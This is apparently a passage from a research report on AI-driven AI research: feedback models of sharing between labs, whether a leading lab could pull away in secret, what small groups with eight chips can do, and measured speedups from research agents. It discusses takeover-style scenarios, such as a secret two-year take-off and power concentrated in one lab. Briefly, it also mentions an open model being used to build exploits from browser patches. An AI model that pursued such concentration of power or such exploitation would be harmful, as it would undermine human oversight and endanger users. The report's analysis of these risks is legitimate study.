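| 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.33 |

Without the other groups, A's gain would shrink to 0.22 after three cycles. With them, the total grows by 10% per cycle.

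The table also shows A's lead over B shrinking from 1 to 0.35, then to 0.12 and 0.04. For equal groups, each cycle multiplies the lead by the internal feedback minus the feedback from one other group, here 0.6 − 0.25, or 0.35. A lead can grow only if that factor is above 1. The groups together can therefore accelerate while every lead between them shrinks, which is close to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a group whose internal feedback is above 1 and whose gains hardly help anyone else.

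The matrix also gives a simple measure of locality, the share of a group's total feedback that comes from inside the group. Here that share is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%.

Sharing sustains progress only if gains also flow back to the groups they came from. Suppose B and C keep sharing with everyone, but A stops sharing and only learns from them. A's gains no longer reach B or C, so the network reproduction number falls to 0.85, the value for B and C together, and gains die away in all three groups. In this example, A's secrecy hurts A as well, because A still depends on the others' progress. A group with internal feedback above 1 could sustain its gains alone.

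### Three arrangements

Burtsev simulates three arrangements of this kind. All start from his earlier scenario in which a single developer's reproduction number barely exceeds 1.

In the closed arrangement, the leading laboratory has an internal feedback of exactly 1.00, two others have less than 1, and the three learn little from each other. In the open ecosystem, three groups all have internal feedback below 1 but learn a lot from each other. In the global competition, every bloc of countries has internal feedback below 1, but exchange between the leading blocs raises the network reproduction number to about 1.15. Research effort is measured relative to the single-developer scenario.

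| Arrangement | Research effort | Feedback delay (years) | Years to first AGI | Years to first ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The open ecosystem gets from AGI to ASI in less than half the time the closed laboratories need, although its groups put in less effort and wait longer to benefit from each improvement. Global competition reaches AGI first because more effort goes into it, but the open ecosystem overtakes it before ASI.

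These results show only that sharing can matter more than effort, because all the parameters are illustrative and Burtsev has no data on how much real groups gain from each other. The open ecosystem does well because he gave it strong transfer between groups. With weak enough transfer, it would have been the slowest of the three, since nothing else in its settings makes up for its lower effort. The times are also for whichever group gets there first, so they do not measure how far behind the others are.

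### How gains spread

Measuring the transfer between groups would be difficult because gains spread in several ways, and each carries something different.

Readers of papers and published code learn that an idea worked and roughly how to repeat it, but they still need the chips and staff to use it. Papers also tend to leave out the many ideas that failed.

Anyone who downloads open weights gets a working model without paying for the original training run. The weights do not include the training data or the code that produced them, so the recipient has to work out much of the training method.

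A developer can also improve its model through distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training its own to give similar answers. This requires only ordinary access to the stronger model. Distillation helps a weaker model approach the stronger one, but by itself gives no reason to expect the weaker model to overtake it. Labs also distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

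Staff who change employers bring knowledge that nobody has written down, including which experiments failed and why. This can save a rival a lot of computing time. Even a rumour can help, because a lab that knows a method exists can search for it with more confidence.

Secrecy blocks some of these channels better than others. A lab can stop publishing papers and weights, though it cannot take back what it has already published. It can prevent distillation by keeping a model internal, but then it cannot sell access to it. It has much less control over what former employees remember, and none over rivals who make the same discoveries independently.

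In Burtsev's model for a single group, a longer delay slows the growth of a lead but does not change whether the reproduction number is above 1. The same reasoning applies to a network, so to bring its reproduction number below 1, secrecy would have to reduce how much a gain eventually helps other groups, not just delay that help. Long delays can also reduce the help, because a rival gains nothing from a leaked idea that it has already found or no longer needs.

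Secrecy might also strengthen a lab's internal feedback, for example by freeing chips that would otherwise serve customers. Suppose all three groups in the example above become more secretive, so that each transfer falls from 0.25 to 0.1. If nothing else changes, the network reproduction number falls from 1.1 to 0.8. If the freed chips also raise each group's internal feedback from 0.6 to 0.8, it falls only to 1. The three groups together then improve more slowly than before, but leads last longer. After three cycles, A's lead over B would be about a third of its original size, compared with 4% in the open case.

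### What researchers expected

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers, among other things, whether labs would release AI systems that could do a meaningful part of AI research or keep them internal. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at frontier labs, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. They were asked in August and September 2025.

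Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such systems internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or what governments did. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of all 25, for those who expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use.

The most common reason researchers gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that releasing the system would speed up competitors. In ten, they mentioned the shortage of chips. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a lab would lose money by renting those chips to customers. In six, they raised the danger that capabilities would spread to others, including through distillation. One researcher expected labs to train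 a large model, keep it to themselves and sell only cheaper models distilled from it.

Money was the main reason for expecting labs to release their systems, given in ten interviews. A startup founder argued that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year, which requires growing revenue. Researchers in seven interviews thought governments might stop labs from keeping such systems to themselves. Three doubted that a lab could keep its advantage even if it tried, because staff move between labs, spies steal secrets, and other labs make the same discoveries independently.

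These counts are useful for seeing the range of arguments but not for judging how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found some participants through their own contacts, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The choice between release and secrecy is also less sharp than it appears in the question. A lab can do some of each by using its best model internally for six months before selling a weaker version.

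Expectations like these can also change the outcome. In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky distinguished three situations. Progress may be smooth enough that nobody dominates even if discoveries aren't shared. It may be steeper, so that one participant will dominate if they all keep their discoveries secret but not if they share them. Or there may be cliffs, where a single discovery lets its owner take over no matter what others do. Expectations are self-fulfilling only in the second situation, where fear of a winner-take-all race leads labs to stop sharing, which creates such a race. Yudkowsky thought AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that people can talk themselves into treating almost any big technology as a total war, and asked for a much better argument that AI was different.

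### How the leading lab could pull away

The strongest case for a runaway leader today starts with a frontier lab whose best model does much of its research. It does not require a small team, a secret theory of intelligence or incompatible designs. Because the model is both the lab's product and its main research tool, keeping it internal denies rivals the use of the model as well as its design. The lab can still read its rivals' papers, download their open models and hire their staff. Yudkowsky anticipated this in 2008, when he wrote that a participant could withdraw from a sharing agreement and build up private advantages while watching everyone else's open progress.

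Copying also becomes less effective as progress speeds up. Suppose rivals can reproduce everything the leader does six months later. At the old pace, they are six months of progress behind. If three years of progress fit into one, as in many of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the same delay would leave them 18 months of progress behind on average, even if the leader got no better at keeping secrets.

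Access to chips could further widen the gap between the leading lab and the others. A leaked method may let a lab repeat one result, but the lab also needs to run experiments to find the next. If those experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two specifications, only labs with huge data centres can keep up. A leader could also move chips from serving customers to research when research becomes most valuable.

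The project would not have to keep its secrets for very long. Yudkowsky thought his argument would still hold if the take-off lasted two years. Hanson objected that if outsiders noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues feared that the first group to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. Some form of worry about concentrated power came up in six of the interviews.

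The case is plausible, but it depends on the leader's internal feedback being strong enough without help from others. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues put the feedback well below 1. It has probably risen since, but nobody has shown that any lab's feedback is above 1 without outside help. The leader would also have to pay for its chips while keeping its best product off the market. Its closest rivals would probably have similar models within months, and they could start automating their own research without copying anything.

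A growing gap also may not last. Rivals that stay six months behind would go through the same acceleration six months later. Once the leader ran into harder problems and slowed down, its rivals would start to catch up, unless it had used its lead to take their chips or customers, or to stop them from continuing.

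## What a small group can do without a frontier lab's chips

The rivals that might stay close behind a leading lab have large data centres, while five people at a university might have one machine with eight H100s, chips that many labs used to train models from 2023 on. At 40% of top speed, a normal rate for a well-run job, the eight chips perform about 3.2 × 10^15 calculations a second, or 8 × 10^21 in a month. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train, which would take the university group's machine 57 years.

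The group could still improve a model that someone else trained, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Catching up with the best closed models is harder. Advancing the frontier means finding something the labs do not have, and a group with eight chips can do this only if methods that work in small experiments also improve large models.

### Whether small findings grow

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements each saved less than half of the compute. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an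 LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then trained models of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, increased its advantage over the LSTM as the models grew. That advantage was 7.9-fold at a low standard of accuracy, 29-fold at a higher one and, by extrapolation, 77-fold at the amount of compute typical of 2017. Based on these figures, the advantage appears to roughly double each time compute rises tenfold.

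Later changes to the transformer, by contrast, saved about the same percentage of compute at every size tested, so a small group could find such an improvement on a few chips and expect it to help a larger model. But these changes account for little of the total gain. At 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6. At 10^16 calculations, the whole gain might be only 20-fold.

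Cunningham and colleagues cite this study for rates of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to 98-fold and 8-fold. The totals above work out to lower rates, 2.1-fold and 1.3-fold a year, but the contrast is similar.

This is less bad for small groups than it sounds, because eight H100s perform the 10^16 calculations of the "small scale" in about three seconds. In about seven weeks they perform 1.3 × 10^22, the scale at which the gain is 3,360-fold. The five people at the university can therefore use most of the progress that researchers made up to 2023, but they cannot run many experiments at that scale. If they run 50 experiments a month, each gets about 1.7 × 10^20 calculations.

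The figure of 3,360 also rests on a long extrapolation from very small models, and it is sensitive to how fast the LSTM improves with scale. Researchers have spent much less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops at 2023, before most of the recent work on reinforcement learning and agents.

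Their results do show that a single rate of algorithmic progress can mislead. Suppose developers keep using one modern design and only train larger models each year. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

### If better algorithms need more compute

Forecasters usually assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

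capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until *T* grows too. A small group with a fixed budget would hit this ceiling however good its ideas were, and so would a frontier lab if its supply of chips stopped growing.

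They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Nobody had much reason to look for a method that would help only with far more chips than anyone owned, and nobody could have tested it. By the same reasoning, researchers with a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. An AI system improving itself on a fixed stock of chips might do the same.

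The reply is plausible, but we can't confirm it from history because the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year throughout the period. A better test would be to give strong research teams a small, fixed budget for several years and measure whether progress at that scale speeds up.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Research papers give more direct evidence of how much compute a discovery takes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models of 2024 or their direct predecessors. The two models are Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett went to the original paper, added up the compute for every model the researchers had trained, and estimated the speed of their hardware.

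The table gives some of his totals, with the time that the university group's eight H100s would need for the same work.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | Calculations | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Gets the same result with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2 days |
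| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Makes a finished model cheaper to run | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1 week |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Divide compute between model size and training text | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | Uses only part of the network for each word | 1.2 × 10^23 | 14 months |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 | almost 4 years |

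The transformer accounts for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and a small group could now repeat the experiments behind it in an afternoon. Its inventors worked at Google, but they trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it was already noticeable at the scale they used.

Barnett then asked what share of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. The share was about half whether the cap was eight H100s or the total number of calculations used to train GPT-2. He concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

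Nine of the innovations took almost no computation to develop, because they are faster ways to get a mathematically identical result and don't need a long training run to show that they work. Some still required a lot of hardware. Developing one method for splitting a model across chips, for example, took the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A small group could not have developed this method, but would also have had little use for it.

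The estimate that half of the innovations would survive a cap could be too high, because Barnett counts only the published experiments and leaves out failures, the earlier work they built on and any later tests at larger scale. It could also be too low, because the researchers used the chips they had, and under a cap they would have planned more carefully or let their machines run longer. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, although the transformer mattered far more than most of the others.

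The biggest problem with applying the result to the present is that innovations have been taking more compute. Among those that took a measurable amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. Eight of the 36 date from 2024, and seven of those took more than 6 × 10^22 calculations, over a thousand times as many as the transformer. If the trend continues to 2028, the median will be 10^24 calculations, or about ten years on eight H100s. Some of this growth probably happened because laboratories got richer, not because problems got harder, since researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments.

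### A method that needs one chip

These innovations all belong to the current approach to AI, which works better with large amounts of compute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) asks what would happen if someone discovered an approach that needs very little. He believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that developers are using enormous amounts of compute and engineering to make up for a missing idea.

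Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better idea exists. He describes the cortex as a nearly uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. The brain's design has to fit in the small human genome, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Nobody knows how the cortex learns. If someone found out, Byrnes guesses, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch.

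He also thinks that once such a system does anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario puts the same step at millions of person-years. In his view, tens of thousands of people or organisations could then train a superintelligence.

Byrnes accepts that simple, profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for long, which is a reason to doubt that such a valuable method is still undiscovered. But he gives examples of ideas that were overlooked for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. He expects language models to be no more than helpful tools in the search, like a search engine or a code library. If they discovered the new approach themselves, it would be one more step in AI-driven research.

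The brain proves that a physical system can learn a great deal on very little power, but its method may still be hard to find and may run poorly on a graphics card. Byrnes himself notes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. Their failure could mean that one insight is missing, or that there are hundreds of details to get right.

The short path from an unimpressive system to a superintelligence is the hardest step to accept. New technologies usually start out poor and improve over years. If the new method did too, frontier labs would notice it and use their own chips to develop it. A lab with a million chips can run as many one-chip experiments in a day as someone with one chip can run in 2,700 years. The small team would stay ahead only if it kept the method secret or needed very few experiments, so the argument depends heavily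 on the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years.

Gundlach and colleagues found that a new design can change how much a model gains from extra compute, which gives Byrnes some support. We can therefore learn little about an unknown method from today's scaling curves. However, the transformer, their one clear example of a better design, made large amounts of compute more useful.

### Improving a model that somebody else trained

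No one has built the kind of AI that Byrnes imagines, so for now small groups rely on models that larger organisations have trained. How much they can do with an open-weight model depends first on how good it is when they download it.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index, the ECI. In the first five months of 2026, the lag averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Across past models, a gain of 6.5 points corresponded to a 2.7-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, 8 points correspond to a 3.4-fold increase.

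Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from October 2026 that puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The UK government's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

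That difference is probably because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Research on a new problem is more like a private test, so an open model used for AI research will probably be more than four months behind.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how far ahead the best closed model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

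Memory is the next obstacle. Suppose the downloaded model has 400 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on the university group's machine, whose eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Training it in the ordinary way takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the program also has to store the correction to each weight and a running record of past corrections. The total is about 6,400 gigabytes, which would take ten such machines.

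A small group without a frontier lab's chips can leave a model's original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, or it can choose a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

Neither option lets the group do everything a lab can do with its own model. Training a few extra weights works well for teaching a model a particular style or kind of task, but it may not be enough to give it a broad new ability. Without the original training data, the group may also have trouble repairing skills that get worse during the new training.

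Still, a downloaded model can already do some skilled work on a modest budget. Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Finding better ways to train AI is a different task, but it also benefits from many cheap attempts, each with a clear test of success.

### Falling costs

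In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, research that an agent can do today for $100,000 would cost about $7,700 a year from now and less than $600 in two years.

This is the cost of running a model, and the cost of training one probably falls more slowly. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, and that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together, these cut the cost of training to that level by about three-quarters each year. If algorithms improve only at the slower rate that Cunningham and colleagues report at small scale, the cost roughly halves each year.

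Lower prices make a lab's money go further too, so they don't bring a small group any closer to the labs. They matter most when a task requires only a certain level of ability. Once an agent is good enough to do useful research, the number of groups that can afford one grows very quickly as prices fall, even if the labs have moved on to something better. Much of the saving comes from new models that do the same job with less computing, so if companies stopped releasing them, small groups would have to find those savings themselves.

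### Catching up with the frontier

Small groups did not train the open-weight models that trail the frontier by only a short time. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, spent far less on research computing than OpenAI, but the $216 million in Denain and Wu's figures is still well beyond a university team's budget. The short lag shows how soon small groups can get a model of a given quality, but they would need much longer to train one themselves.

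Catching up takes less compute than leading. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, was trained with an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 calculations and scored 146 on the ECI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, scored 142 with about eight times as much training compute. The confidence ranges of the two scores overlap, but the newer model was probably at least as capable. Later developers can copy methods that others have tested, and they may be able to train on a stronger model's answers. These advantages shrink as developers get close to the frontier, because there is less left to copy.

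Even so, 4.2 × 10^24 calculations would take eight H100s over 40 years. Many small groups could shorten that by pooling their machines, but ordinary training makes this difficult because the machines have to exchange their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, each exchange involves about 20 gigabytes. That takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, while a training step may take only a few seconds.

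A method called DiLoCo avoids much of the problem. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine their changes. If they do this every 500 steps, the exchange adds an average of 0.3 seconds per step. The copies diverge between exchanges, so developers have to find an interval that saves enough time without harming the model.

In 2024, Jaghouar and colleagues used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens, or fragments of words, took about 6 × 10^22 calculations, roughly a hundredth of the number used for Kimi K2.5. Barnett says this line of research is worth watching because rules that target large training sites would work less well if developers could spread the same job over many small ones.

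Some later stages of training are easier to spread across distant machines. When a model is trained on scored tasks, much of the compute goes into generating attempts. A distant machine can generate them with a copy of the weights that is updated occasionally, and it only has to send back text and scores.

Small groups would still need enough chips, even with better methods for training across scattered sites. Matching Kimi K2.5's training run in three months would take about 1,900 H100s. If distance did not slow training at all, more than 230 groups with eight chips each would still have to agree on one model and give up all their other experiments.

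A few companies own far more than that. A machine with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have powered well over 100,000 of these machines, even after allowing for cooling. Small groups can also rent chips, but renting 1,900 for three months costs millions of dollars and makes the group dependent on a company with a large data centre.

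### Advancing the frontier

A small group can't realistically train the world's best general model with known methods. But it can still discover a method that makes larger models better, as Muon's developers did in the NanoGPT speedrun.

A small group's main handicap is that it cannot test a method at full size, so it has to predict the results of a large run from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model of near-frontier experiments, a lab that can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of the size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments from the same chips. By that measure, better theories of how models change with scale could help a small group more than another machine would. Frontier labs would also benefit from these theories, but they can already run the large test.

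The group can also publish its method and let a lab test it, so an idea developed on a few chips can reach the frontier without the group needing more. If the method produces a better model, the lab decides whether to sell access to it. If the lab sells access, the group gets a stronger research assistant and can continue the loop. Otherwise, the group gains only whatever the method does for its own small models.

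The group would probably miss some discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could make small models worse but large models better. A group with eight chips would test it, see the poor result and drop it.

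## What AI research agents have achieved in large labs and on small budgets

A university team with eight chips can use much the same research agents as a frontier lab, and the agents have similar strengths and weaknesses in both places. They do very well when somebody has defined a score that a machine can check quickly, but badly when they have to decide for themselves what is worth finding out. The main differences are that a frontier lab can run more agents and can use their results directly in its next model.

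### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

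Anthropic also gives every new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code evidently left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs will not speed up by nearly as much. Comparing the models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

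Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview.

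In all of those moments, the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, the judge would prefer the suggestions of a model with rates of 64% and 20% to the researcher's choices 42% of the time. Nobody knows the real proportions, but these results don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

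In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. A workday here is eight hours, so the figure amounts to about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. It counts running time, so an agent that takes twice as long to do the same job counts double.

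The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. For comparison, METR estimates that a junior AI researcher is paid about $150 an hour, or $1,200 a day.

OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still need a lot of supervision. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

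OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks, which range from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text that agents produced, but a plan takes far fewer words than a program, so this share could stay small even if agents began to make important decisions.

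### Why these figures say little about the pace of progress

Merged code, running time and spending all measure activity, and some of that activity is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, such work made up 27% of their work with Claude. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic got more reliable software, but it did not save four years of research, because it would probably never have assigned someone to the job.

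Coding is also only part of a researcher's work. If it takes up 40% of the week and AI makes it eight times as fast, the researcher gets only about 1.5 times as much done. Anthropic's engineers, for example, already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the chip supply had also grown significantly since 2025, which would have raised the number even without agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its metrics suggest. A month before that record, it judged that none of its new models had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

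Asking staff how much AI helps them avoids some of these problems but creates others. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the survey provides little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately.

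By August, Anthropic believed that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The AI Futures Project later used METR's work at the company to estimate a speedup of 1.7 times, which is consistent with Anthropic's view. Both are far below the eightfold increase in code.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

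METR's experiment is very close to the test Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, and the better tool did bring the next improvement sooner. But it was a pilot on a single task with an obvious score. Both groups also had AI help, so the result measures the gain from a newer model, not AI's whole contribution.

### What small budgets can buy

The best-known example of agents doing research on a small budget is Karpathy's run, which made training about 11% faster in two days on one chip. In his set-up, which he calls autoresearch, an agent tries changes to a training recipe and keeps each one that improves the score.

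METR gave agents a harder starting point and more money. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun cut the training time on eight H100s from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes in April 2026. METR's agents started from a March 2026 record, when few easy improvements were left. Each agent could use up to 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the model and the chips.

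GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains came from lucky runs and vanished when METR's researchers ran the final code again many times. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly the gain from one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timings in its own training logs.

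METR estimates the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people overtake agents, at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These estimates depend heavily on the cost of human labour. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 in human labour instead of $2,500, the horizons fall to $120 and $160. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost, but a cheaper one probably would not have produced a much larger speed-up.

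The two agents began from very different code, which helps explain why Karpathy's achieved an 11% gain on one chip and the other achieved 1.5% on up to 32. Dozens of contributors had already spent an estimated 1,650 hours on the speedrun, so Karpathy's agent probably had many more easy improvements left to find.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several other projects in which agents did better. The company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search on the same speedrun and reported that its agents beat a human baseline. PostTrainBench, a public test, gives agents a fixed amount of time to train small language models to answer questions better. Agents do best by experimenting until the time runs out, but GPT-5.5 kept stopping early and needed prompting to continue.

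The most striking result on a modest budget comes from Anthropic, whose agents worked on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% on a test, and the strong model would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of a gap like this in a week, which would mean a score of 64.6%. The agents recovered 97%, or 79.4% in this example, in a total of 800 hours of work and with about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

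### Judgement that saves chip time

A small group has little computing power, so it gains a lot from an agent that chooses experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability separately from coding. A "researcher" model designs the experiments and interprets the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, using up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same eight tasks with the same coding assistant and budgets, but without AI help in designing experiments.

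The best expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a person. The university team's machine has enough chip time for 144 such attempts a month.

For frontier models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a substitution they call naive, and the probability that better research judgement alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%.

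The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true if scores rise slowly late in an attempt. For example, if an expert scores 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40, a model that is only about 5% better at every point reaches 100 in 20 hours, which gives it a ratio of 2. The three-month doubling is therefore good evidence that models waste less computing, but much weaker evidence that they find better solutions.

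### Whether the gains feed back

A better training recipe is useful, but it makes self-improvement recursive only if it leads to a better AI researcher. Most of the low-budget projects don't produce one.

| Project | Budget | What improved | Did it produce a better research agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's autoresearch | One chip for two days | Training code for a small model | No, the small model cannot do research |
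| METR's NanoGPT runs | Up to $10,000 each | A training recipe for a small model | No, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's weak-supervisor project | About $18,000 of computing | A method for training strong models | Not so far |
| Development of Claude | A frontier lab's research budget | Code and experiments for the next Claude | Yes, with people directing the work |

Claude's development is the clearest case of an AI research agent helping to build a better one. Claude does much of the work on its successor, and each successor has been better at the kind of task in Anthropic's speed test. In a weaker example, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Luna is less capable than Sol, so this did not give OpenAI a better research agent.

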